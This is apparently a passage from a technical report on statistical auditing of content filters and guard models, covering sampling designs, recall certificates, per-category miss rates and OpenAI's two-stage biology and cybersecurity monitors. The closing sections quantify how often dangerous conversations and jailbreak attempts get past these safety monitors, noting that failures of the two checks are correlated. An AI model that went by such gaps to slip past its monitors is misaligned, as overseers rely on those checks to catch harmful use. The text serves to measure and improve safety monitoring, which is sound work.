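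The text of removed comments was mostly unavailable, so the researchers counted every removal as a correctly removed personal attack. Their recall figures are therefore upper limits, even before accounting for sampling error. The last two columns show the number of labels they calculated each method would need for a 20% margin.

| Subreddit | Attacks in 400 visible comments | Comments removed | Highest possible recall | Random labels | Stratified labels |
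|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 28 | 0.77% | 9.9% | 1,401 | 1,033 |
| r/AskReddit | 19 | 0.70% | 12.9% | 2,142 | 1,425 |
| r/wow | 17 | 0.75% | 15.0% | 2,455 | 2,078 |
| r/pcmasterrace | 16 | 0.89% | 18.2% | 2,567 | 1,488 |
| r/sex | 12 | 2.06% | 40.7% | 3,556 | 2,477 |
| r/legaladvice | 6 | 7.65% | 83.6% | 7,591 | 5,027 |

The assumption about removals matters most for r/legaladvice, where moderators also delete many off-topic comments. If only a tenth of its removals were personal attacks, its recall would be 34% instead of 84%. For r/politics, the assumption can only overstate recall, so moderators removed at most about one attack in ten.

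The published confidence intervals are too narrow. For r/politics, Wei and colleagues estimate a visible prevalence of 7.0% from 400 labels, with an interval from 6.4% to 7.6%. That is a margin of about 8% of the estimate, yet they calculate that even a 20% margin requires 1,033 labels. If the 400 comments were a simple random sample, the exact interval would run from roughly 5% to 10%, and stratification would narrow that only a little. The corresponding interval for recall is about 7% to 14%, not the published 9.2% to 10.7%. For the same reason, the data do not conclusively support the researchers' claim that r/politics has the highest prevalence of attacks. The difference between the 28 attacks found there and the 19 in r/AskReddit could easily be chance.

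The savings from stratification ranged from 15% to 42%, less than in the simulation but still worthwhile for a model trained on another forum. A report under the DSA would cover six months or a year instead of the study's one month, and it would count only automated removals, which the Reddit data did not distinguish from removals by human moderators.

### Weighted sampling at Pinterest

Stratified sampling gives every post in a bin the same chance of selection, while weighted sampling sets the chance for each post individually. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a weighted sampling system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year.

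The system measures exposure: the share of all views in a day that went to violating content. If item j had C_j views, and Y_j is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, this prevalence is

θ = Σ C_j Y_j / Σ C_j.

When violating content is measured by views, one image with a million views counts as much as a million images with one view each. The Commission asks for a measure of this kind in the qualitative section of its template. The measure cannot be converted directly into recall, because nobody knows how many views a removed post would have had.

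In a simple version of the design, the chance q_j of drawing item j is proportional to C_j × s_j, where s_j is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The full version adds a small constant to the score so that even an item with a score near zero can be drawn. It also has adjustable exponents that control how strongly views and scores influence selection.

There are far too many items to hold in memory, so the system can select a sample in a single pass. It gives each item a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −ln(U)/w_j, where w_j is the item's weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with larger weights are therefore more likely to be kept.

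Such a sample contains far too many risky items, so the estimator divides each by its chance of selection:

estimate of θ = Σ (C_i Y_i/q_i) / Σ (C_i/q_i),

where the sums run over the sampled items. This formula is for draws with replacement; the single-pass version uses a close relative. In the simple design, C_i/q_i is proportional to 1/s_i, so each sampled item counts in inverse proportion to its risk score. An item with a score of 0.8 is 40 times as likely to be drawn as an equally popular item with a score of 0.02, and counts one fortieth as much. As with stratification, poor scores widen the interval but do not bias the result, apart from a small bias in the ratio that disappears in large samples. When Pinterest updates its scoring model, it runs the old and new versions side by side to check that the estimates agree.

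Dobi and colleagues compared this design with one that weighted items only by views. In three policy areas, adding the risk scores made violations 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as common in the sample. The number of labels needed falls by a somewhat smaller factor, because each violation found this way gets less weight in the estimate. In the paper's simulation, 0.5% of items were violations, and the average risk score was 0.8 for violations and 0.2 for other items. Those settings imply that violations become 3.9 times as common in the sample and that the number of labels needed for the same precision falls by a factor of about 3.6.

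Pinterest samples between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area, which typically lets it detect a change in prevalence of 5% to 6.5%, relative to the average, from one week to another. It can afford this volume because a language model does most of the labelling, so the model's mistakes also enter the estimates. Dobi and colleagues found that in many policy areas, day-to-day changes came less from sampling error than from labelling quality and shifts in the mix of topics, which a larger sample does not correct. They keep the actual prevalence levels confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the size of these samples with the 96(1 − p)/p that random sampling would need.

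Weighting helps least with violations to which the scoring model gives low scores. The system rarely draws them, and when it does, one item can move the day's estimate. Dobi and colleagues keep a record of every sampled item so that people can check such cases by hand. The problem is probably worst when a platform uses the same model to remove content and to choose the sample, because the violations still on the site are then the ones that model scored low.

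## Auditing the content that a filter lets through

Wei and colleagues estimated recall by labelling some of the comments that a filter had left up. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove that no audit can avoid this step, and they calculate how many labels it takes to certify that few misses got through. They write about document search for lawsuits and reviews of medical research, where people read only the documents that a search tool picks out, so any relevant document it leaves out is lost for good. The results carry over to a harm filter if "relevant" means harmful and the tool's picks are the flagged items. The items that the filter passed are then what they call the excluded pool.

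### Missed mass and miss rate

The missed mass is the share of all items that are both harmful and passed. What the authors call the conditional miss rate is the usual miss rate. Two identities connect these quantities to ones from earlier sections:

missed mass = prevalence × miss rate = (share of items passed) × (residual prevalence).

In the worked example, the miss rate is 30% but the missed mass is 0.3%, because only 1% of the messages were harmful.

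A certified limit on the missed mass can sound much stricter than it is. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of a population with a prevalence of 1% and a certified missed mass of at most 0.5%. Up to half of the harmful items could still have got through, so the certificate guarantees a recall of only 50%.

Residual prevalence, which lawyers call "elusion", can mislead in the same way. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, compare two searches that each leave an unread pile in which 2% of the documents are relevant. The searches can have very different recall, because one pile may be larger and so contain more relevant documents, and because one search may have found many more relevant documents than the other.

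### Why labels on flagged items cannot bound the misses

Suppose a rule uses labels on flagged items to compute an upper limit on the missed mass. The rule may also use the filter's decision on every item and any amount of unlabelled text. The limit must hold at least 95% of the time, whatever the true labels are.

A second platform could have the same texts, filter and labels on flagged items, but with every passed item harmful. The rule gets the same data from both platforms, so any given limit is equally likely on both. On the second platform, the missed mass is the entire excluded pool, so the limit must be at least that large 95% of the time. The same must then be true on the first platform. The filter in the worked example passed 9,732 of 10,000 messages, so the rule can guarantee only that the missed mass is at most 97.32%, which is known without any labels.

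Even a precision of 100% on a million flagged items would not show how many harmful items the filter missed. An extra assumption could make an estimate possible, for example that the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, but labels on flagged items cannot test this assumption for the low-scoring items that the filter passed. Test sets built from harmful texts that a filter caught in the past have a related fault, since that filter's recall on them is 100% by construction.

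The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation decisions, so outsiders can label samples of both flagged and unflagged posts. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, checked 1,000 flagged posts, drawn in nearly equal numbers from nine categories, and judged 83.7% of them harmful. Weighting the categories by how often Bluesky applied them in 2025 would raise the figure to about 95%, mainly because all the sampled "porn" labels were correct. This sample could not measure recall because it contained only flagged posts. The researchers then labelled 1,000 random posts and found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had flagged six. Recall was 22%, with an exact 95% interval of 9% to 42%.

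Singh and colleagues also looked for harmful posts that moderation had missed. For each of 336 flagged posts containing an image, they found the most similar unflagged post in a large random collection. Of these, 36 were harmful posts that both Bluesky and its open-source moderation rules had passed. The researchers call the resulting 10.7% a lower bound on lost recall, but it is a share of the matched posts, not of all harmful posts, so it does not give the platform's miss rate. The missed posts are more useful for repairing the filter. In 22 of the 36 cases the image classifier's score was below a threshold, and in the other 14 the image scored highly only in classes that no rule used.

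### How many labels an audit needs

Let N₀ be the number of items in the excluded pool, and suppose an auditor wants to rule out m or more misses. The simplest audit draws n passed items at random, labels them and issues a certificate if none is harmful. If the pool contained m misses, the chance of drawing none of them would be at most (1 − n/N₀)^m. Setting this equal to δ gives

n = N₀(1 − δ^(1/m)), which is never more than (N₀/m) ln(1/δ).

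For 10 million passed items and a target of fewer than 1,000 misses, the required sample size n is 29,913. Labelling the sample takes about 50 hours at 600 labels an hour, the speed of Wei and colleagues' annotator.

A cleverer audit might choose each item in the light of the labels so far, but Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that this cannot help much. Suppose an audit reads T items from a pool with no misses and issues its certificate. Now hide m harmful items at random in the pool. Each item that the audit reads has a chance of m/N₀ of being one of them, so the chance that it reads any is at most mT/N₀. If it reads none, it sees exactly what it saw before and issues the same certificate, which is now false. A valid audit may do this with probability at most δ. If the audit must also certify a perfect filter with probability at least 1 − β, the average number of labels on passed items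 has to satisfy

average T ≥ (1 − β − δ) N₀/m.

Using earlier labels to choose which items to label next doesn't help, because every label from the content that a perfect filter lets through is "harmless", so the labels give no basis for choosing. Labelling all the flagged content doesn't help either.

With β and δ both at 5%, the formula gives a minimum of 9,000 labels in the example, about a third of what the simple audit uses. Most of the gap arises because the proof uses mT/N₀, a loose upper bound on the probability of reading a hidden item. Using the actual probability raises the minimum to about 28,000, so the simple audit uses close to the fewest labels possible for a filter without misses.

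Legal reviewers have often used a much smaller sample. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on 2,399 documents and tests a stopping rule built on that number. A sample of that size is enough to estimate elusion within two percentage points at 95% confidence. Two percent of 10 million items is 200,000 misses. Finding no misses in the sample narrows the margin, but is still consistent with about 12,500 misses among the 10 million.

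### When the audit finds a miss

A single miss among the 29,913 labels raises the bound from 999 to about 1,580, and the audit fails. Even a filter with 500 misses in the pool, half the permitted number, fails 78% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a filter can have at most 17 misses in the pool.

An auditor who had planned to allow one miss would have needed about 47,400 labels. Starting with 29,913 labels and continuing to 47,400 if one miss turns up gives the filter two chances to pass. With exactly 1,000 misses in the pool, it would pass at the first stage 5% of the time and at the second stage another 2.6% of the time, so the true failure probability would be 7.6%.

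The auditor can keep the total at 5% by dividing it between the stages in advance. With 2.5% for each, the audit passes after about 36,800 labels with no misses, or about 55,600 with one miss. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) describes a more flexible method. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new label, that with high probability all contain the true value. Auditors who use one can stop or continue whenever they like, but have to choose the method before seeing any labels.

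### Certificates for missed items and for recall

The Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the draws are independent, as they are from an endless stream. For a sample drawn without replacement from a finite pool, the exact distribution of the number of misses found is hypergeometric. The certificate is again the largest value that the sample leaves plausible, in this case the largest number of misses m for which finding x or fewer has probability at least δ. When x is zero, that probability is

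C(N₀ − m, n) / C(N₀, n),

the number of samples that avoid all m misses divided by the number of possible samples.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider a corpus of 100,000 sentences, of which the filter flags 30,000 and passes 70,000. The auditor labels 300 of the passed sentences and allows a failure probability of 2.5%.

| Misses found in 300 labels | Largest number of misses in the pool | Bound on missed mass |
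|---|---|---|
| 0 | 853 | 0.85% |
| 1 | 1,287 | 1.29% |
| 2 | 1,668 | 1.67% |

For a sample with no misses, the binomial bound is 855, close to the hypergeometric bound because the 300 sampled items are a tiny part of the pool of 70,000. The two bounds differ more when the sample makes up much of the pool. If an auditor labels every item in a pool of 1,000 and finds no misses, the hypergeometric bound is zero, while the binomial bound at 95% confidence is still two.

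Sampling only the excluded pool saves labels in this example. A random sample of the whole corpus would need 431 labels for the same bound, because 30% of them would fall on flagged sentences, which cannot be misses. Harm filters usually flag so little that the saving is very small, and in the worked example it would be less than 3%.

To certify recall, the auditor also needs to know how many harmful items the filter caught. The two-pool certificate combines a sample from each side:

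recall ≥ (lower bound on items caught) / (lower bound on items caught + upper bound on items missed).

The two failure probabilities add up, so allowing 2.5% for each bound gives 95% confidence overall. In the example, the auditor labels 500 flagged sentences and finds 100 relevant ones. This gives a lower bound of 4,983 relevant sentences in the flagged pool. With at most 853 missed, recall is at least 85.4%. The simple estimate would have been 100%, because the sample contained no misses. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warned that small samples create this false impression of perfect recall.

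If people have reviewed every flagged item, the number of harmful items caught is known, and only the unflagged items need to be sampled. If the sample shows that the filter missed fewer than 1,000 harmful items, recall is guaranteed to be at least 95% for a filter that caught 20,000, but the guarantee is only 50% for one that caught 1,000.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen had already used the hypergeometric distribution to decide when people screening research papers can stop reading. Their method draws a random sample from the unread papers and tests whether recall could still be below the target. They compared it with the practice of estimating the total number of relevant papers from an early sample and stopping at 95% of that estimate. With 20,000 papers, 500 of them relevant, and an early sample of 1,000, that practice would stop before reaching 95% recall 48% of the time. In another 29%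 of cases, the estimate would be so high that people would have to read every paper. A later evaluation, *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, tested 15 stopping methods on 81 datasets and found only one that reliably met its recall target, though it tended to stop later than necessary.

### Separating design from certification

The team must hold out the audit sample like any other test set and fix the rule for the audit before anyone looks at the labels. Suppose the sample of 29,913 contains three misses, and the team adds three rules that block exactly those texts. The same sample now contains no misses, so the formula would put the number of misses in the pool below 1,000. But the team has removed three items and learned nothing new about the rest. The team can use the labels from a failed audit to design a better filter, but that filter then needs a fresh sample.

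*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of detecting deception by language models, applies this separation to a dataset of more than 160,000 labelled examples. The dataset's builders used four inexpensive models to filter out doubtful labels, then drew a fresh random sample to test whether at most 5% of the remaining labels in each family of examples were wrong. They divided the 5% failure probability equally among 29 certificates, allowing 0.17% for each. One family failed because 5 of its 299 sampled labels were wrong. It would have passed with four errors, or with five if it had been the only family tested.

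A team that chooses among several filters listed in advance pays the same price. For ten filters, a certificate of at most 1% harmful items in the excluded pool needs 528 clean labels per filter instead of 299. Choosing each new filter in response to the previous scores can cost far more. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, compare the two cases for k classifiers tested on n examples. Apart from constants, the largest error in the measured accuracies is

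- √(ln k / n) if the team fixes the classifiers in advance, and
- √(k / n) in the worst case if it chooses them adaptively.

With 100 classifiers and 10,000 examples, the two errors are about 2 and 10 percentage points. An analyst can produce the larger error without seeing a label, by submitting random classifiers and combining those that score slightly above chance in a weighted vote. The combination looks accurate on the test set but is no better than chance on other data.

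Accidental overfitting is usually milder. Researchers have reused the test set of the image benchmark ImageNet many times, and the models that score best on it still do well on newly collected images. Feldman and colleagues attribute this partly to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, since more classes make worst-case overfitting harder to reach. Their strongest attack on ImageNet gained only about 3 percentage points from 5,000 queries. A harm filter gets less of this protection when the audited decision is whether to flag an item, because that decision has only two outcomes.

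Some methods limit the damage when a holdout set must be reused. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents an algorithm that lets analysts validate many adaptively chosen hypotheses on one holdout set. One way to do this is to add noise to the reported scores. Another is the Ladder algorithm, which reports a new score only when it is significantly better than the previous best.

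Thresholds are a special case because a team can choose among them without dividing δ. Lowering a threshold makes the filter flag more and miss less, so the team can list its thresholds and its target in advance and test the thresholds in order. It starts with the lowest, uses the full 5% for each test, stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. The team can end up with a threshold that breaks the target only if the lowest such threshold on the list passes its test, and the chance of this is at most 5%, however long the list is. The result certifies one threshold against one target. If the team wants bounds for all the thresholds, or changes the target afterwards, it has to divide δ again.

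### Dependence within a fixed corpus

In the finite-corpus model, the texts, their true labels and the filter's decisions are fixed, and only the auditor's draw is random. The parameters of the hypergeometric formula are therefore the size of the pool, the number of misses in the pool and the size of the sample, and the formula doesn't depend on how the texts were produced.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10 million passed items are nearly identical messages from one fraud campaign. The auditor's chance of drawing none of them is the same as if 1,000 strangers had each written a different message, so the certificate of fewer than 1,000 misses is just as reliable. The similarity would matter if the messages were treated as draws from a stream of future traffic, because they would then be strongly dependent. The dataset in *Telling FIBS* contains several turns from the same conversations and reworded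 copies of some examples, but this repetition does not invalidate a bound on the share of wrong labels in that dataset.

The auditor must draw individual items uniformly at random. Someone who picks 300 users and labels 100 messages from each has 30,000 labels, but the formula does not apply because messages from the same user enter the sample together rather than independently. The certificate also covers only the corpus that the auditor sampled, so even a correct count may be of little use if the campaign sends another 50,000 messages the next month.

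### Wrong labels and reworded texts

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari assume that every audit label is correct, and they relax this assumption only for the missed-mass certificate based on independent draws. If labellers recognise at least a share s of the harmful items they see, the bound on residual prevalence is valid again once divided by s. With s at 80%, a clean sample of 29,913 would bound the misses at about 1,250 instead of 1,000, and restoring the bound of 1,000 would take about 37,400 labels. The auditor has to get s from another source, because the audit cannot reveal harmful items that its labellers overlook.

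When labellers mark harmless items as harmful, this bound only becomes more conservative. The same mistakes are more serious for the two-pool certificate, because in the flagged pool they inflate the number of harmful items the filter seems to have caught. A recall guarantee therefore needs a limit on both kinds of labelling mistake, or a more careful second review of the labels. The authors leave richer models of disagreement between reviewers to future work.

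They also offer a certificate for reworded texts. The auditor takes a random sample of harmful items, generates variants of each by a method fixed in advance, such as a particular paraphrasing model, and counts the items with at least one variant that gets past the filter. If none of 300 items has such a variant, then at most 1.2% of all harmful items do, at 97.5% confidence. The bound covers only variants from that method. The sample must also represent all harmful items, and when harm is rare, collecting 300 at random can take more labelling than the rest of the audit. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it would take about 300,000 labels.

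## Guard-model benchmarks: a separate error rate for each harm category

A guard model is a language model trained as a misuse classifier. Each certificate so far has covered a single rate, but a guard with 12 harm categories has 12 miss rates, and someone who runs a counselling service needs the one for self-harm. The rates the tester wants to bound determine how many more labelled examples a test needs as the number of categories, k, grows.

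For a fixed classifier, the number of harm categories, k, doesn't affect the bound on the overall error rate. Each assigned category is either right or wrong, so the number of errors is binomial whether the policy has two categories or 2,000. In both cases, a sample of 299 with no errors shows with 95% confidence that the overall error rate is below 1%. Only bounds computed from the classifier's own training data grow with k.

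### A certificate for every category

To certify that the miss rate in one category is below 5%, a tester needs 59 harmful examples without a miss, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If the tester does this for 12 categories, and each certificate has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 46%.

The remedy is to divide δ, as for a choice among candidate classifiers. Each category gets a failure probability of δ/k, and the number of clean examples per category has to satisfy

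0.95^n ≤ δ/k, which gives n ≥ ln(k/δ)/ln(1/0.95).

| Categories | Failure probability for each | Clean examples for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 59 |
| 12 | 0.42% | 107 | 1,284 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 149 | 14,900 |

Dividing δ among the k categories raises the number of labels per category slowly, because k appears only inside a logarithm. With 100 categories, each needs about 2.5 times as many labels as a single category would. The total grows by another factor of 100 because each category needs its own examples; a fraud message can't be used to estimate the miss rate for self-harm. The method also wastes very few labels. If the samples are independent, an exact calculation still gives 107 examples per category for 12 categories, and saves one example per category for 100.

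The tester need not divide δ if they make only one statement, "every category has a miss rate below 5%", and make it only when all the samples are clean. In that case, 59 examples per category are enough. If the statement is false, some category has a miss rate of at least 5%, and that category's own sample would come out clean less than 5% of the time. However, a single miss in any category prevents the tester from making the statement. A tester who wants to publish a separate bound for each category, including the ones that did badly, needs the larger samples.

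Even those sample sizes are minimums. A classifier that misses 1% in every category, a fifth of the permitted rate, has a 34% chance of missing none of 107 examples, so on average it would pass in about four of the 12 categories. With 150 examples per category, the tester can allow one miss in each, and the chance of passing rises to 56%.

Collecting positive examples is usually harder than labelling them. If a category makes up one in 10,000 items, a random sample needs about 1.07 million items to yield 107 positives. Labelling that sample at 600 items an hour takes roughly 1,800 hours. The same sample serves every category, so the rarest one determines its size. Risk-weighted sampling reduces the number of items to label. Most guard-model benchmarks avoid the problem by using examples that people wrote or selected to be harmful, but the error-rate certificate then covers texts like those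 in the benchmark and may not hold for live traffic.

### Seven datasets with 100 harmful items each

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, put seven public datasets through one protocol. They cover very different material:

- BeaverTails: prompts paired with responses, in 14 harm categories
- XSTest: harmless prompts that look harmful, with harmful counterparts
- Ethics: descriptions of moral and immoral actions
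- WildGuard: prompts that include jailbreak attempts
- Aegis: prompts and interactions labelled under a fine-grained taxonomy
- ToxiChat: offensive dialogue
- ToxiGen: statements about social groups, often hateful without using a slur

Hu drew 198 to 200 items from each, about half of them harmful, and had six general-purpose models and four dedicated guards judge the same items. The general-purpose models were all given the same instruction to choose option A to flag the item or option B to leave it, and to state a confidence. Hu left Ethics out of the guards' results because their policies do not cover everyday morality.

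Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Their accuracies, 54% and 68%, don't show that most of Llama's errors are false alarms and most of OLMo's are misses. Miss rates also vary widely between datasets. The table shows them for OLMo and Mistral-7B, with exact 95% intervals calculated by assuming 100 harmful items per dataset.

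| Dataset | OLMo-2-7B misses | Interval | Mistral-7B misses | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 94% | 87% to 98% | 38% | 28% to 48% |
| Ethics | 79% | 70% to 87% | 6% | 2% to 13% |
| ToxiGen | 72% | 62% to 81% | 0% | 0% to 4% |
| ToxiChat | 66% | 56% to 75% | 7% | 3% to 14% |
| WildGuard | 31% | 22% to 41% | 16% | 9% to 25% |
| Aegis | 21% | 13% to 30% | 4% | 1% to 10% |
| XSTest | 16% | 9% to 25% | 0% | 0% to 4% |

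A hundred items per dataset are plenty to show that OLMo is much worse on BeaverTails than on XSTest, but barely enough to certify a low miss rate. Five of the six general-purpose models missed nothing on XSTest, which bounds the miss rate at 3.0% for a single model on that dataset alone. If the bounds must hold for all seven datasets at once, the figure rises to 4.8%, so a model's miss rate can be certified below 5% on every dataset only if it misses nothing on any of them. If the bounds must also hold for all six models, 42 bounds in total, zero misses on a dataset certify only a miss rate below 6.5%.

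Splitting a dataset by harm category leaves few items in each. BeaverTails has 14 harm categories, so 100 harmful items spread evenly would give each about seven. A guard that caught all seven in a category could still have a miss rate as high as 35% there, or 55% if the bounds have to hold for all 14 categories together.

Hu defends the sample size by showing that the ranking of the models and the direction of their errors hardly change with 100 items per dataset. But those smaller samples were drawn from the same 200 items, so they agree with the full set partly because they overlap with it. These models also differ so much that their ranking could be stable even if the estimated rates were imprecise.

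The dedicated guards flagged far fewer benign items than the general-purpose models, but two of them missed much more.

| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |

ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails. Its developers never meant it to catch some of these items, but the misses are still errors for a platform that uses it as its only filter. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the datasets of the same names, but this can't explain all of their lead over the other guards. Even if they had missed nothing on their own datasets, their average miss rates on the other five would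 be only 13% for WildGuard and 20% for Aegis.

A general-purpose model needs a prompt to act as a classifier, so these error rates apply to the model and prompt together. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo's miss rate on Ethics fell from 80% to 2%, while its false-positive rate rose from 3% to 73%. A team that rewords its moderation prompt after testing the classifier therefore needs to test it again.

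Hu also ranks the models by expected cost and finds that OLMo is the best choice when at most 5% of content is harmful. With both errors weighted equally and a prevalence of 5%, OLMo's expected cost is 0.95 × 0.098 + 0.05 × 0.541, or about 0.12, while a program that flags nothing would have an expected cost of 0.05. When harm is rare, equal weights, like accuracy, can favor a program that flags nothing, so this ranking is a weak reason to choose OLMo, which misses 54% of harmful items.

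### How averages and mergers hide a weak category

Mistral-7B's average miss rate over the seven datasets is 10%, but its miss rate on BeaverTails is 38%. The average is a macro-average, which weights every dataset or category equally, whatever its size. If the macro-average of k miss rates is m, a single category can have a miss rate as high as km. For example, a guard with 12 categories and an average miss rate of 5% might miss 60% of self-harm content and no harmful content in the other 11 categories.

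A micro-average pools all the harmful items before calculating the rate, so large categories dominate. Merging categories in a taxonomy has the same effect. Suppose a merged "violence" category contains 950 threats, of which the guard misses 2%, and 50 instructions for making weapons, of which it misses 60%. The merged category's miss rate is 49 in 1,000, or 4.9%. In general, if a merged category has miss rate m, a subcategory that makes up a share w of it can have a miss rate as high as m/w. When w is smaller than m, the guard could be missing every item in the subcategory.

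Developers merge small categories to get enough examples for training and testing, as with the seven-category classifier built from AILuminate's 12 hazards. But once categories are merged, readers can no longer see that one of them is untested, and they can easily mistake the combined error rate for one that applies to each original category.

Reports on new guards often lead with an average over benchmarks. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, which classifies a text by asking whether the label "safe" or "unsafe" better explains its words. Its headline results are the best average rank and the best average F1 score on seven benchmarks kept out of training. F1 is itself an average, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An F1 of 0.8 is compatible with a miss rate of zero and a precision of 67%, and also with perfect precision and a miss rate of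 33%. An average rank omits the size of the differences between guards. Both measures are reasonable for comparing research methods, but neither gives an operator an upper limit on the miss rate.

Reporting the worst category's error rate next to the average is better, as long as its sample size is included, because small samples can produce extreme rates by chance. If a guard model's true miss rate is 5% in each of 12 categories, and the test has 20 harmful examples of each, at least one category will show a miss rate of 15% or more about 61% of the time. A team could then spend a month trying to fix a category that is no worse than the others.

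### When the classifier confuses one harm with another

Miss rates leave out cases where the classifier mistakes one harm for another, which the full confusion matrix includes. With k classes, including "benign", the matrix has k(k − 1) kinds of error, so 12 harms and a benign class give 156, and a policy with 27 harms and a benign class has 756.

Bounding all of these takes fewer labels than one might expect, because each labelled example counts towards every cell in its row. A self-harm message that the classifier called "hate" is also one that it did not call "weapons" or "fraud". With 13 classes, a tester who wants to bound each of the 156 rates below 5% divides δ by 156 and needs 157 examples per class, or 2,041 in all, assuming no errors in any cell. In the worked example, the classifier put none of the ten self-harm messages under weapons and one under hate, so the separate bounds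 for those two confusions are 26% and 39%.

Separate limits on each cell give too loose a limit on the row's total error rate. With twelve possible confusions at just under 5% each, nearly 60% of a category's texts could be misclassified. If the total matters, the tester should count all the errors in the row together and compute one binomial bound.

Sometimes people want to regroup the assigned categories after the test, for example to find out how often self-harm ends up under anything that goes to the police. To be safe for every possible grouping, the estimates must hold for 2^k sets of classes at once. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each set gives

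n = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²)

examples for one row. For a margin of five percentage points, this is about 2,400 examples with 13 classes and about 14,500 with 100. Here k enters the sample size directly rather than through its logarithm, because each additional class doubles the number of groupings.

Much of this precision is unnecessary if the platform treats the categories alike. If a filter blocks weapons and fraud in the same way, confusing them affects only its statistics. The confusion matters when the two labels lead to different actions. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a taxonomy for biological threats that separates weaponisation from high-risk dual-use work, meaning research that could serve a vaccine or a weapon. For ordinary users, the system is meant to withhold detailed help with both. Vetted life scientists can get detailed answers on dual-use topics,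 but the block on weaponisation stays. Mistaking weaponisation for dual-use research would therefore be harmless with ordinary users but dangerous with vetted scientists, even though the classifier and its confusion matrix are the same.

An operator can express this by assigning each kind of error a penalty between 0 and 1 and averaging the penalties over a random sample. The average is a single bounded quantity, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, and the bound again does not depend on k. The operator has to fix the penalties before anyone sees the results.

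### OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor

OpenAI checks conversations for biological threats in two stages. A fast topical classifier flags content about biology, then a slower reasoning model places the flagged content in the taxonomy and determines whether to block it. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision for the topical classifier, and 83.8% recall and 64.7% precision for the reasoning model. It had measured these rates for ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that used the same monitoring models.

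The two recalls were measured on different populations. The first stage recognised 96% of biology conversations as biology. Dangerous conversations are surely a small share of these, and if they made up less than 4%, the classifier could have missed all of them and still scored 96%. Nothing suggests that it did, but the figure can't rule it out, just as recall for a merged category doesn't establish recall for each harm within it. The 83.8% was measured on a deliberately hard set, which included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk research, so it probably understates recall on ordinary dangerous requests. The system blocks a text only if both stages catch it, so its overall recall on any set of texts can't exceed either stage's recall on that set.

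For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI tested the two stages together. The test set contained difficult cases derived from real traffic, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples.

| Domain | Recall overall | On prompts | On generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

The test set and the unit of measurement both changed, so the rise from 83.8% to 94.8% is not evidence of a better monitor. OpenAI describes the reasoning monitor's performance as comparable to that for GPT-5.5. The results also include no precision or false-positive rate, which matters because a monitor that blocked everything would have a recall of 100%.

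The overall recall is higher than the recall for prompts or generations alone, most likely because a conversation counts as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the model's output. If the two checks failed independently, they would both miss 12.3% × 10.3%, or 1.3%, of the dangerous biology conversations. The reported figure is 5.2%, four times as high. In cybersecurity, the overall miss rate of 19.4% is almost the same as the 20.2% for generations alone, so checking the prompt as well adds very little. If this explanation is right, a conversation that gets past one check is more likely to get past the other.

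Neither set of results includes a sample size or a confidence interval. If the biology set had 250 dangerous conversations, the monitor would have missed 13, and the exact interval for recall would be 91% to 97%. With 1,000 dangerous conversations, it would be 93% to 96%. These intervals describe uncertainty about recall on texts like those in the test set, which OpenAI made harder than normal traffic.

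OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two-stage design and the same way of building the test set. It does give 95% intervals for a different test, in which attackers tried to jailbreak the models with the monitors switched off. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, resisted 79.8% of the cybersecurity attacks (75.4% to 83.5%) and 90.5% of those in the category "Violence: severe" (87.1% to 93.1%). All five category scores are consistent with a sample of 400 prompts per category. A sample of that size is enough to show that the model really is weaker in its weakest category than in its strongest, a difference that an average of 85% would have hidden.

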